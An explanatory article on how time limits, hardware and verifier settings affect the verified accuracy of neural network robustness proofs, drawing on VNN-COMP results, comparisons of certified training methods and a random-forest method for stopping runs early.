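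Verifiers also use the same hardware differently. α,β-CROWN and Oval process batches of sub-problems on the GPU. VeriNet spreads sub-problems over the CPU cores and can use the GPU to speed up some calculations. Extra CPU cores would probably help VeriNet most, and a faster GPU would probably help the other two more than VeriNet.

A limit can apply to a whole image or to each rival class separately. To prove a CIFAR-10 image robust, a verifier has to rule out nine rivals, so a limit of 100 seconds per rival allows up to 900 seconds per image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same limit would allow up to about five and a half hours. In VNN-COMP, a robustness instance normally covers all rivals under a single limit. In the Marabou benchmark, however, each instance covers only one rival, the class that follows the correct one in the dataset's numbering, so a proof does not rule out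 the other eight.

A verifier's settings can matter as much as the machine it runs on. Zhou and colleagues tested three configurations of their method, BICCOS, on a version of the oval21 benchmark with 30 instances. The basic configuration proved 73.3% of them. Exploring several search trees at the start lowered this to 70.0%. An automatic configuration, which can also add constraints from a general-purpose solver, proved 86.7%.

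### Three verifiers with 600 seconds each

Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same kind of machine, with one H100 GPU per run and the settings each verifier's developers had chosen for VNN-COMP. The table gives the number of instances each verifier solved within 600 seconds.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected ("5 100") | 960 | 868 | 580 | 430 |
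| MNIST, fully connected ("8 100") | 947 | 767 | 501 | 387 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 929 | 918 | 868 | 842 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 980 | 979 | 931 | 958 |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | 500 | 193 | 176 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, oval21 | 500 | 210 | 158 | 201 |

On the "5 100" network, α,β-CROWN solved 868 of the 960 instances, twice as many as Oval. The instances are the images that the network classified correctly among the first 1,000 in the test set. Kaulen and colleagues count an instance as solved if the verifier completes a proof or finds a counterexample, although the caption of their results table calls the solved instances "certified", which could suggest proofs alone. They don't report the two kinds of result separately, so α,β-CROWN's verified accuracy on the 1,000 images is at most 86.8% and could be well below that.

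Of the 1,000 images, α,β-CROWN left 9.2% undecided, VeriNet 38.0% and Oval 53.0%. A reader who saw only Oval's result might conclude that the network is extremely hard to verify, when most of the difficulty came from Oval.

More time would not necessarily have closed the gap. Assuming every unsolved run used its full 600 seconds, α,β-CROWN's 868 solved runs took about 58,000 seconds in total, so at most 241 of them could have taken more than 240 seconds each. That means it solved at least 627 images within 240 seconds, more than VeriNet solved in 600. On small networks like this one, α,β-CROWN also uses a general-purpose optimization solver to tighten its bounds, which may explain part of its lead.

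A fixed conversion factor between verifiers can't correct for such differences. VeriNet solved more instances than Oval on the first three benchmarks in the table but fewer on the last three. On the small convolutional network, α,β-CROWN's lead over Oval shrinks to 21 of 980 images.

### One network under successive verifiers

A network's published verified accuracy can rise without any change to the network, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv. This is one of the seven networks on which Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS, and they list the results of successive verifiers on it at ε = 2/255. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS both extend β-CROWN with additional constraints, which GCP-CROWN takes from a general-purpose solver and BICCOS derives from finished branches of its own search. MN-BaB is a separate branch-and-bound verifier, and ERAN is an older tool whose result here comes from a method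 published in 2021.

| Verifier | Method published | Time limit | Machine | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 2021 | Undocumented | From an earlier paper | 41.5% |
| β-CROWN | 2021 | 200 s | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 45.5% |
| MN-BaB | 2022 | 600 s | From an earlier paper | 42.5% |
| GCP-CROWN | 2022 | 200 s | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 48.5% |
| BICCOS | 2024 | 200 s | H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 49.0% |

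Attacks put the upper bound at 50.0%. If the proofs are correct, the robust accuracy on these images lies between 49.0% and 50.0%. ERAN's older figure was therefore at least 7.5 percentage points too low. MN-BaB's was at least 6.5 points too low, although MN-BaB had three times as long per image as BICCOS.

Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN so that newer hardware would not affect the comparison. The rise from 45.5% to 49.0% therefore comes from better methods. On the images each method proved by branch and bound, β-CROWN needed about 63,800 sub-problems on average, GCP-CROWN 28,600 and BICCOS 9,900. These averages cover slightly different images because each method proved a different number. But BICCOS proved the most, and the additional images were probably hard, so the comparison is more likely to understate its advantage than to exaggerate it.

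All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 images, so the half-point difference between GCP-CROWN and BICCOS would be a single image. Newer methods don't always do better. On the MNIST network in the same set, GCP-CROWN reached 70.5%, while the older β-CROWN reached 71.0%.

The ranking of verifiers depends on the network. With 200 seconds per image, Venus2 reached 47.5% on CNN-A-Adv, two percentage points more than β-CROWN. On a related network, CNN-A-Mix, it reached 33.5%, nine points less than β-CROWN and 15 less than BICCOS. A verified accuracy from an old paper can therefore be too low by an amount that depends on the network, and comparing it with a new network's result doesn't separate progress in training from progress in verification.

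### How the competition equalizes conditions

In VNN-COMP, each team chooses one of three Amazon servers with the same rental price, so a limit in seconds is also roughly a limit on spending. The last column shows how many of the 13 verifiers used each server in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Server | Virtual CPU cores | Memory | GPU | Verifiers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
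| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

A team can change servers from one year to the next. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, PyRAT ran on the server without a GPU that year. In 2026 it ran on the one with an A10G. Besides speed, the choice may affect whether the verifier accounts for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it does on a CPU, but they don't say the same of GPUs.

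Start-up time would put slow-starting verifiers at a serious disadvantage on instances with short time limits, so the organizers measure it and adjust the limits. They run each verifier on trivial networks and treat its shortest run as its start-up time. In 2026 this ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, with α,β-CROWN at 5.6 seconds. The safeNLP benchmark allows 20 seconds per instance, so without the adjustment ACT would lose more than half of its time to start-up, compared with about 1% under a 1,000-second limit.

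The competition has given no bonus for speed since 2025, so developers can use slower, more thorough methods without penalty as long as those methods finish in time. Each verifier also receives the limit as an input and can adjust its run to fit. For example, α,β-CROWN reserved the first 40% of its time on the "5 100" network for tightening bounds. Developers choose these settings, so the competition compares expert-tuned verifiers. With default settings, the same programs may give weaker results within the same limit.

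These rules make the competition a fair test of which verifier solves more within a given budget, but its results still aren't comparable with those from other machines. When Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with verifiers from outside the α,β-CROWN family on competition benchmarks, they took the other verifiers' results from competition reports and noted that the hardware was different. On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS proved 125 instances on an H100 and PyRAT had proved 67 in the competition, but part of that gap may come from the GPU.

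### Why the share solved is not a verified accuracy

α,β-CROWN won the main part of the 2026 competition, known as the regular track, and solved 3,164 of its 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. These totals combine proofs with counterexamples, and they cover aircraft controllers and power grids as well as image classifiers. Even for a single image benchmark, however, the share solved can be far from the verified accuracy, because the proposers often remove easy images.

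The vision transformer benchmark excludes every CIFAR-10 image for which an attack finds a counterexample or a fast incomplete method finds a proof. Its proposers randomly selected 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images that the incomplete verifier CROWN could prove robust, but keep a small proportion with known counterexamples, about 18% on CIFAR-100, to expose verifiers that report false proofs.

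The benchmark keeps only the images that neither the attack nor the fast method can settle. Two hypothetical networks illustrate how this affects the percentages.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misclassified | 300 | 300 |
| Attack finds a counterexample | 150 | 530 |
| Fast method proves robustness | 400 | 20 |
| Left for the benchmark | 150 | 150 |
| Verifier proves robustness | 90 | 90 |
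| Share of the benchmark solved | 60% | 60% |
| Verified accuracy | 49% | 11% |

The results of SuperSimple, a verifier that uses only an attack and fast bounds, with no branch and bound, show how thoroughly the filtering worked. Its developer entered it partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware classification benchmark. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it found 33 and 35 counterexamples but completed no proofs, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and 139 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet instances.

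Filtering also makes false proofs harder to detect. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other verifier reported more than 111. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT solved only 49 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 160. ACT's method may suit the transformer networks, or the program may have an error. The competition results don't show which, because the organizers penalize a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample, and the proposers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find one.

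### Instances that had already timed out

The benchmark called Challenging Certified Training offers a more direct test of what a different verifier or machine can do. Of its 60 instances, ten from each of six networks, α,β-CROWN had originally settled 42 within 1,000 seconds and left 18 undecided. In the competition, the average limit was 360 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

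| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, so on these networks a good attack was enough for most of the non-robust images that any verifier settled. α,β-CROWN's advantage was in proofs of robustness, where it completed 27, more than any other verifier. It still solved four fewer instances than in the original runs, when it had more time.

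Ladner and colleagues don't mark which instances had timed out before. Judging by the running times, the instances for each network are in order of difficulty, with the three former timeouts last. If so, no verifier settled 11 of 13 former timeouts from five of the networks. The other two had counterexamples. Vibecheck found one in about 2 seconds, and α,β-CROWN found the same one in 12. Only Vibecheck found the other, in about 4 seconds.

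An image that one verifier leaves undecided after 1,000 seconds can therefore take a few seconds with another verifier, or with the same one after its developers change its settings or code. Both new results were counterexamples, so they do not raise verified accuracy.

The shorter limits also seem to have left some instances unsettled. α,β-CROWN had originally finished six instances in 100 to 1,000 seconds that no verifier settled under the shorter limits. Ladner and colleagues don't say which machine produced the original results, so a slower GPU may have contributed.

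Running times on individual instances also show that no fixed ratio converts one verifier's seconds into another's. α,β-CROWN took 15 seconds to prove one instance and Vibecheck took 70, but on another instance from the same network, α,β-CROWN took 181 seconds and Vibecheck took 75.

### Reusing published running times

Researchers who can't rerun a competing verifier sometimes adapt its published results to their own time limit. Deng and colleagues did this for FocusBranch by counting a competitor's proofs as timeouts if they took more than 1,800 seconds. This is better than comparing results from two different limits, because it removes the proofs that needed the competitor's extra time.

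The adjustment doesn't correct for the speed of the machine. Suppose the new machine would run the competitor twice as fast as the old one. A proof that originally took 3,000 seconds would then take 1,500 and finish within the 1,800-second limit, but the adjustment counts it as a timeout. The right cutoff for the old times would be 3,600 seconds. If the new machine were half as fast, the right cutoff would be 900 seconds, and the adjustment would credit the competitor with proofs it could not have completed in time.

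The adjustment also keeps the competitor's original settings. A verifier configured to run for hours may spend a long time on preparation that makes the later search faster. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, its developers might shorten that stage, and the verifier could then complete some of the proofs that the adjustment removes, though published times don't show how many.

The effect of the machine is easier to estimate. If the earlier paper lists the time of every run, a researcher can count how many proofs finished within several cutoffs, such as 900, 1,800 and 3,600 seconds. If the competitor's count is nearly the same at all three, a twofold difference in machine speed hardly matters. If the count changes by more than the difference between the two verifiers' counts, the researcher needs to rerun the comparison with both verifiers on the same machine.

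## Can the limit change which network looks more robust?

Yes, the ranking of two networks can reverse when the verifier gets more time, because proofs take much longer for some networks than for others. The CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues retrained with published settings are an extreme case. For ε = 2/255, the table shows the share of test images that CROWN proved robust without search and the share that survived an attack.

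| Training method | Proved by CROWN | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |

On quick proofs alone, CROWN-IBP looks best and SABR worst. But in the papers that introduced MTL-IBP and SABR, complete verifiers reached verified accuracies of 63.24% and 62.84%. The CROWN-IBP and IBP networks fail on more than 42% of the images under attack, so their verified accuracy would stay below 58% however long the verifier ran. The complete results are for the original networks, not the retrained copies, but a gap of five points is probably too large for that to matter.

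A run without search in effect has the shortest possible time limit. Results change less between two ordinary limits, and sometimes the results at the shorter limit are enough to rule out a change in which network looks more robust.

### When a lead is conclusive

Suppose a sound verifier tests networks A and B on the same images with the same limit. A's robust accuracy is at least V_A, and B's is at most V_B + U_B. The results therefore show that A is more robust if

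V_A > V_B + U_B.

A's lead in verified accuracy is conclusive only if it exceeds B's share of unresolved images. A's timeouts don't matter, because resolving them could only increase its lead. If A has a verified accuracy of 62% and B has 60%, the lead is conclusive when B has 1% of its images unresolved, but not when it has 5%.

The same condition rules out a swap at any longer limit, provided the verifier does the same work in the same order, because extra time can't raise B's verified accuracy above V_B + U_B. If the condition fails, a longer limit might swap them.

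A lead that fails the test doesn't show that A is the more robust network. This verifier still proved more images robust for A within the limit, and that may be all that matters to someone who needs a proof for each image.

Even a conclusive lead applies only to the test images, and extending it to new images of the same kind adds sampling error. With 10,000 images and accuracies near 65%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points if the two networks fail independently. It is smaller if they tend to fail on the same images, which seems to be common. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 images that the verifier could not prove robust for any of six certified networks, where they would have expected almost none if the failures were independent.

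### Six networks with 1,000 seconds per image

Ladner and colleagues describe six networks, which form three pairs. Each pair has a standard seven-layer network and a wider version, both trained with MTL-IBP for the same dataset and radius. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 images per network, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out.

| Setting | Network | Verified | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
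| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so none of the leads is conclusive. Even in the first pair, where the standard network leads by 5.76 points, a large margin in this field, it could still be the less robust of the two.

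Which network is more robust depends on how many of each network's timeouts are robust images. The standard network has 576 more images proved robust than the wide one. For the wide network to overtake it, at least 577 of the wide network's 1,433 timeouts must be robust if none of the standard network's 658 are, and at least 1,235 if all 658 are. If the same share of timeouts is robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust once that share exceeds about 74%.

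The other two rankings look less likely to be reversed. At 8/255, the wide network has 89 fewer proofs than the standard network, and the two have 132 and 134 timeouts respectively. The wide network could be ahead only if at least 90 of its timeouts were robust and fewer than 43 of the standard network's were. On Tiny ImageNet, the wide network leads by 54 proofs and also has more timeouts. In both pairs, the network with more proofs stays ahead if the same share of each network's timeouts is robust. That is a reason to expect the published rankings to be right, but it doesn't prove them.

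These ranges assume that the network classified every timed-out image correctly. Ladner and colleagues don't state this, but their figures are consistent with it. For all six networks, verified accuracy plus timeouts is at least 9.5 points below ordinary accuracy, so every timed-out image could have been correctly classified. A misclassified image is also unlikely to time out, because it is its own counterexample and the first attack should settle it almost at once. If some did time out, the ranges would be narrower. The first pair's ranges would stop overlapping only if at least 858 of the wide network's timeouts were misclassified images, which is hard to believe, but 44 would be enough at 8/255.

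A time limit can put wider networks at a disadvantage, because each bound takes more computation. Kaulen and colleagues processed 1,024 sub-problems at a time for their standard CIFAR-10 networks, but could fit only 512 on their GPU for the wide ones. They also compared networks of different widths and depths at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds for the non-standard ones. The wide networks did very well overall. But among networks trained with SABR, standard ones made up more than half of the Pareto front, mostly at the end with the highest verified accuracies.

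They warn that the shorter limit may have favoured smaller networks, and the average running times give this some support. The wide SABR networks took 21.4 seconds per image on average, so up to 7.1% of their runs may have timed out, compared with at most 3.5% for a smaller five-layer design.

### Comparing training methods

Mao and colleagues trained networks with six certified methods in one software library and verified them all with MN-BaB. Two of the methods have not come up yet. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines this with SABR's small box. The accuracy under attack also takes account of counterexamples that MN-BaB found during its search, so it serves as the upper end of the range. These are the ranges for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

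| Method | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.41–67.69% |
| STAPS | 64.21–66.09% |
| SABR | 63.61–65.56% |
| TAPS | 61.27–62.62% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11–57.28% |
| IBP | 55.99–56.10% |

The six networks form 15 pairs, and 12 of those pairs pass the test. The three pairs among MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR fail, so the verifier separated the weaker methods from the stronger ones but could not show which network was the most robust.

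Results vary widely across the other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, 14 of the 15 pairs pass, and on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 13 do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only five pass, all of them comparisons with CROWN-IBP, which was well behind the others. No pairs pass on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

Passing the test shows that one network is more robust than another, but not that its training method is better. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the TAPS network passes against the STAPS network by two images, and retraining either one with a different random seed could easily change the result by more than that. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points for this reason. Melis and colleagues tested three MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that differed only in their random seed, and found a mean verified accuracy of 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90 points. In Mao and colleagues' results for that setting,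 the top five methods are within 0.30 points of each other, so we could not tell which method is best even with unlimited verification time.

Comparisons across papers are even harder. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers often quote another method's published figure instead of rerunning the evaluation, even though the verifier and time limit were different. For example, MTL-IBP's lead over SABR at 2/255 was 0.40 points in the papers that introduced the methods, 0.80 in the results from Mao and colleagues, and 0.10 between the best networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for comparison with earlier work. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB as the verifier, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN. SABR's unresolved share with MN-BaB was 1.95%, more than twice the largest of these leads.

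Melis and colleagues compare their own method, AD-CERT, with results quoted from Mao and colleagues. Their own results came from the verifier α,β-CROWN, while the quoted ones came from another verifier, MN-BaB. The table shows AD-CERT's lead over the best quoted result, alongside the share of inputs left unresolved for the network that achieved that result.

| Setting | AD-CERT | Best quoted result | Lead | Rival's unresolved share |
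|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.52% (TAPS) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 93.95% (TAPS) | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 64.41% (MTL-IBP) | 0.67 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 35.41% (MTL-IBP) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 27.73% (MTL-IBP) | 0.46 | 0.76 |

AD-CERT has the higher published figure in all five settings, but each lead is smaller than the share of images left unresolved for the rival network. Running α,β-CROWN on the rival networks might reverse some of these leads, since its predecessor, β-CROWN, proved more images robust than MN-BaB did on CNN-A-Adv.

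AD-CERT's own figures also vary slightly. Melis and colleagues report 65.08% in one table and 65.20% in another for what appears to be the same network at 2/255. They used several types of GPU for certification, which might explain the difference of 12 images.

### Differences that come from tuning

The unresolved share can also help rule out the verifier as the full explanation for a difference. If a new network's verified accuracy is above the old network's upper bound, extra time on the old network could not have closed the gap, so at least the part above that bound must come from the network itself. The table applies this to networks that Kaulen and colleagues obtained by searching for better training settings.

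| Method and setting | Range from Mao and colleagues | Verified accuracy after retuning | Gain that must come from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 20.96–21.16% | 28.86% | 7.70 points |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 57.11–57.28% | 60.94% | 3.66 points |
| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 27.73–28.49% | 30.67% | 2.18 points |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.59–32.77% | 34.41% | 1.64 points |
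| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.61–65.56% | 64.44% | None shown |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41–67.69% | 64.54% | None shown |

The first four gains are mostly or entirely due to training. In the last two rows, the new figure lies inside the old range, so a better verifier or a longer limit could have produced the whole increase. The retuned networks still had higher ordinary accuracy, which does not depend on verification. It rose from 77.86% to 80.15% for the SABR network and from 78.82% to 79.87% for the MTL-IBP network.

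Mao and colleagues separate the effects of software and tuning in one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The published verified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in their library, and better settings raised it to 93.80%. The best method led IBP by 0.52 points in earlier papers, but by only 0.15 after tuning. That remaining lead is inconclusive because it is smaller than IBP's unresolved share of 0.50%.

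Two common practices in this field also shift the reported figures, and a longer time limit corrects neither. Mao and colleagues say that the published results they compared with were the best of three random seeds, whereas they used a single fixed seed. Researchers also often choose training settings using test-set results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

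### The dispute over long limits

Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to develop networks that are quick to verify, and they argue that short limits are enough to tell training methods apart. In the description of the competition benchmark based on the six networks, Konstantin Kaulen also argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees "within reasonable computational budgets". The verification runs that timed out on those networks took about 832 hours without proving anything.

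The two main arguments for long limits are that a 900-second proof is as good a guarantee as a one-second proof, and that a short limit is unfair to networks whose robustness takes a long time to prove. Kaulen and colleagues partly agree, since they also recommend long limits for final results.

Their main evidence for short limits is that a 100-second limit on CIFAR-10 gave the same Pareto fronts as a 1,000-second limit. This is good evidence that the order of verified accuracies is fairly stable between those two limits, but the order at 1,000 seconds is not necessarily the order of robustness. At 2/255, the best SABR and MTL-IBP networks they list are ten images apart, while up to about 5% of runs timed out on average for each method, so the results at either limit don't establish which network is more robust.

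They also selected the networks partly by how many quick proofs each one had, so a network with high robustness but few quick proofs may never have reached the final stage. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how such networks fare under a short limit.

They also used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the ranking by quick proofs matched the ranking after complete verification. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

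| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At 8/255, quick proofs rank the networks nearly the same way as a long search. At smaller radii, quick proofs are much less reliable, especially for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and SABR on Tiny ImageNet. The perfect score for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet means little because it covers only two networks. The other groups are also small, with 5 to 13 networks each, but the pattern makes sense because branch and bound adds most at small radii. Some search is clearly needed at those radii, though 100 seconds may be enough.

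The networks that Melis and colleagues trained with CC-DIST are a better test of the argument about proofs that take a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same teacher and verifier settings, AD-CERT reached a verified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%. Under attack, however, CC-DIST had the higher accuracy, at 69.97% compared with 68.38% for AD-CERT. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT's verified accuracy was also higher, by 4.11 points, and its accuracy under attack was lower, by 1.98 points. The CC-DIST networks may therefore be more robust in both settings despite their lower verified accuracy.

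The network may also just be harder to attack, or less well tuned. The CC-DIST paper reported a verified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, nearly five points more than Melis and colleagues obtained. They think the main remaining difference is the teacher network, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. So a ranking that seems to depend on the time limit may depend at least as much on the training settings.

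Longer limits might not resolve such cases in a practical amount of time. For the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 from Ladner and colleagues, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds could add up to 218 days of running time if every current timeout used the extra time in full. The ranges might still overlap.

There is a strong case for using short limits to choose between training settings. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds saved Kaulen and colleagues 1,104 hours on the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, more than four times the 237 hours they spent optimizing that method's settings. They advise anyone short of computing time to shorten the limit before trying fewer settings, because trying fewer settings hurt the results more. A claim that one network is more robust than another needs more care. If its lead in verified accuracy is smaller than the share of inputs left unresolved for the other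 network, a longer run on both is worth trying. If that doesn't separate them, the paper should not rank them.

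## Can runs that will time out be stopped early?

A verifier's early progress often shows whether it will finish in time, so software can stop many runs that would time out long before they reach the limit. A run that times out uses the full limit and, when timeouts count as failures, adds nothing to the verified accuracy. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 307 of 500 instances unsolved with a limit of 600 seconds. If each of those runs used its full limit, together they took 51.2 of the benchmark's 51.7 hours. Stopping them after a few seconds would have given the same results, but it is difficult to recognize such runs without also stopping some that would have succeeded.

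### A check every ten seconds

Kaulen and colleagues pause the verifier every 10 seconds and predict whether it will finish before the time limit. With a 600-second limit, a run can have up to 59 checks.

Each prediction uses some information that is fixed early in the run, including the correct class's lead on the original image, the lowest margin the attack reached, the lower bounds from the fast methods, and the number of unstable ReLUs. The rest describes the search so far, including the number of sub-problems, the share already closed, the depth of the tree, the current lower bound, and the time taken by the latest batch. For α,β-CROWN, the number of sub-problems and the current lower bound generally influenced the predictions most. The bounds computed before the search mattered mainly at the early checks.

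The predictions come from random forests, each a collection of 200 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data to reach a prediction. Each check has its own forest, trained on data from earlier runs at that point and on whether those runs finished within the limit. Training a forest took about 0.16 seconds on average.

For each image, the procedure is:

1. Run the verifier for 10 seconds. If it finds a proof or a counterexample, report it and finish.
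2. Otherwise, pass the current information to the forest for this check.
3. If the forest's confidence in a timeout is above 0.99, stop the run and report "unknown".
4. If not, continue for another 10 seconds and check again, up to the time limit.

With 200 trees, a confidence above 0.99 in effect requires at least 199 of them to predict a timeout.

In VNN-COMP, stopping a run early when it would have timed out anyway would not change the score, because Ladner and colleagues score "unknown" the same as a timeout and give no bonus for speed.

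### Savings on recorded runs

Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on 11 benchmarks with α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. Some verifiers could not process some networks, which left 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark. They ran every instance with the full 600-second limit and recorded the information for each check. They then simulated early stopping on these recordings with five-fold cross-validation. They divided each benchmark's instances into five groups, trained the forests on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

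On average, the method correctly flagged 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the runs that would have been solved. Both figures exclude runs that finished within the first 10 seconds, before any check.

Running time fell by 64% on average across the 27 combinations, counting each equally even though some took less than 2 hours and others more than 90. Total running time fell by 77%, from 1,072 hours to 242. The table shows some of the individual results.

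| Benchmark | Verifier | Full runs | With early stopping | Solved in full runs | Solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected ("5 100") | α,β-CROWN | 31.4 h | 22.0 h | 868 | 0 |
| MNIST, fully connected ("5 100") | Oval | 90.8 h | 7.9 h | 430 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.3 h | 1.0 h | 979 | 10 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Oval | 6.1 h | 6.1 h | 958 | 0 |
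| CIFAR-10, Marabou | α,β-CROWN | 51.7 h | 2.5 h | 193 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou | VeriNet | 54.3 h | 6.4 h | 176 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | α,β-CROWN | 41.9 h | 1.9 h | 251 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | VeriNet | 29.5 h | 19.4 h | 356 | 2 |

The time saved depends on how many runs time out and how early the forests identify them. Judging by the hours saved on the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN's unsolved runs lasted only about 22 seconds on average before being stopped. On the "5 100" network they lasted about 230 seconds, probably because the forests had little information about the search until then, given the long bound-tightening stage. Oval left only 22 images unsolved on the small convolutional network, so the forests had few timeouts to learn from. They identified 9% of these timeouts and saved no time.

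Lowering the required confidence saves more time but loses more solutions. The table gives totals for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks. Its full runs solved 5,785 instances across these benchmarks.

| Required confidence | Total time | Solutions lost |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 h | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 h | 17 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 h | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 h | 160 |

Most of the time saving comes with the strictest setting, a required confidence of 0.99. Lowering it to 0.5 saves another 36 hours but loses 143 more solutions. The losses can also be concentrated on one verifier and dataset. At 0.5, VeriNet lost 47 of its 356 solutions on Tiny ImageNet.

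### What a wrong stop does to verified accuracy

A wrong stop can lower verified accuracy but can't produce a false proof. The forest only decides when to give up, and an image still counts as robust only if the verifier completes a proof. If L is the share of test images whose proofs are lost to early stopping, the verified accuracy becomes

V(T) − L.

With a sound verifier, this is still a valid lower bound on the robust accuracy R, because V(T) was one. If the stopped run would have found a counterexample instead, the verified accuracy stays the same, but the image moves from F to U and the upper bound on R rises. The interval may therefore widen, but it still contains R.

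Over all 27 combinations, early stopping at 0.99 lost 41 of 13,348 solutions, or 0.3%. It lost at most three solutions in each of 24 combinations. The largest loss was 10 of the 979 solutions that α,β-CROWN found on the small convolutional MNIST network. The instances for that network came from the first 1,000 test images, so verified accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point, and by less if some of the lost solutions were counterexamples.

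That loss is probably a poor guide to the method's usual accuracy. α,β-CROWN left only one image unsolved on this network, so when that image was in the test group, the forests had no unsolved runs to learn from. If they flagged all 11 remaining runs in that round, ten of them wrongly, and made no mistakes in the other four rounds, the average accuracy would be 82% and the average rate of wrong stops 20%, which match the published figures. The software may have mishandled training data with only one outcome. A user could avoid this by turning early stopping off when almost no runs time out, since it would save little time anyway.

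VeriNet's result on the Marabou benchmark raises more serious doubts about early stopping. The forests wrongly flagged 53% of the solvable runs that lasted beyond 10 seconds. There were at most 15 such runs, so early stopping lost only 8 solutions, or 1.6% of the 500 instances. But a fixed 10-second limit would have lost at most 15 solutions and taken no more than about 1.4 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for early stopping. For α,β-CROWN on the same benchmark, early stopping was worth the extra time, because it lost one solution, while a 10-second limit would have lost at least 11.

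### The cost of training runs

The forests are trained on runs allowed the full time limit, and the reported savings don't include the time those runs took. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate forests for each verifier and benchmark, so their results don't show how well a forest trained on one network would work on another.

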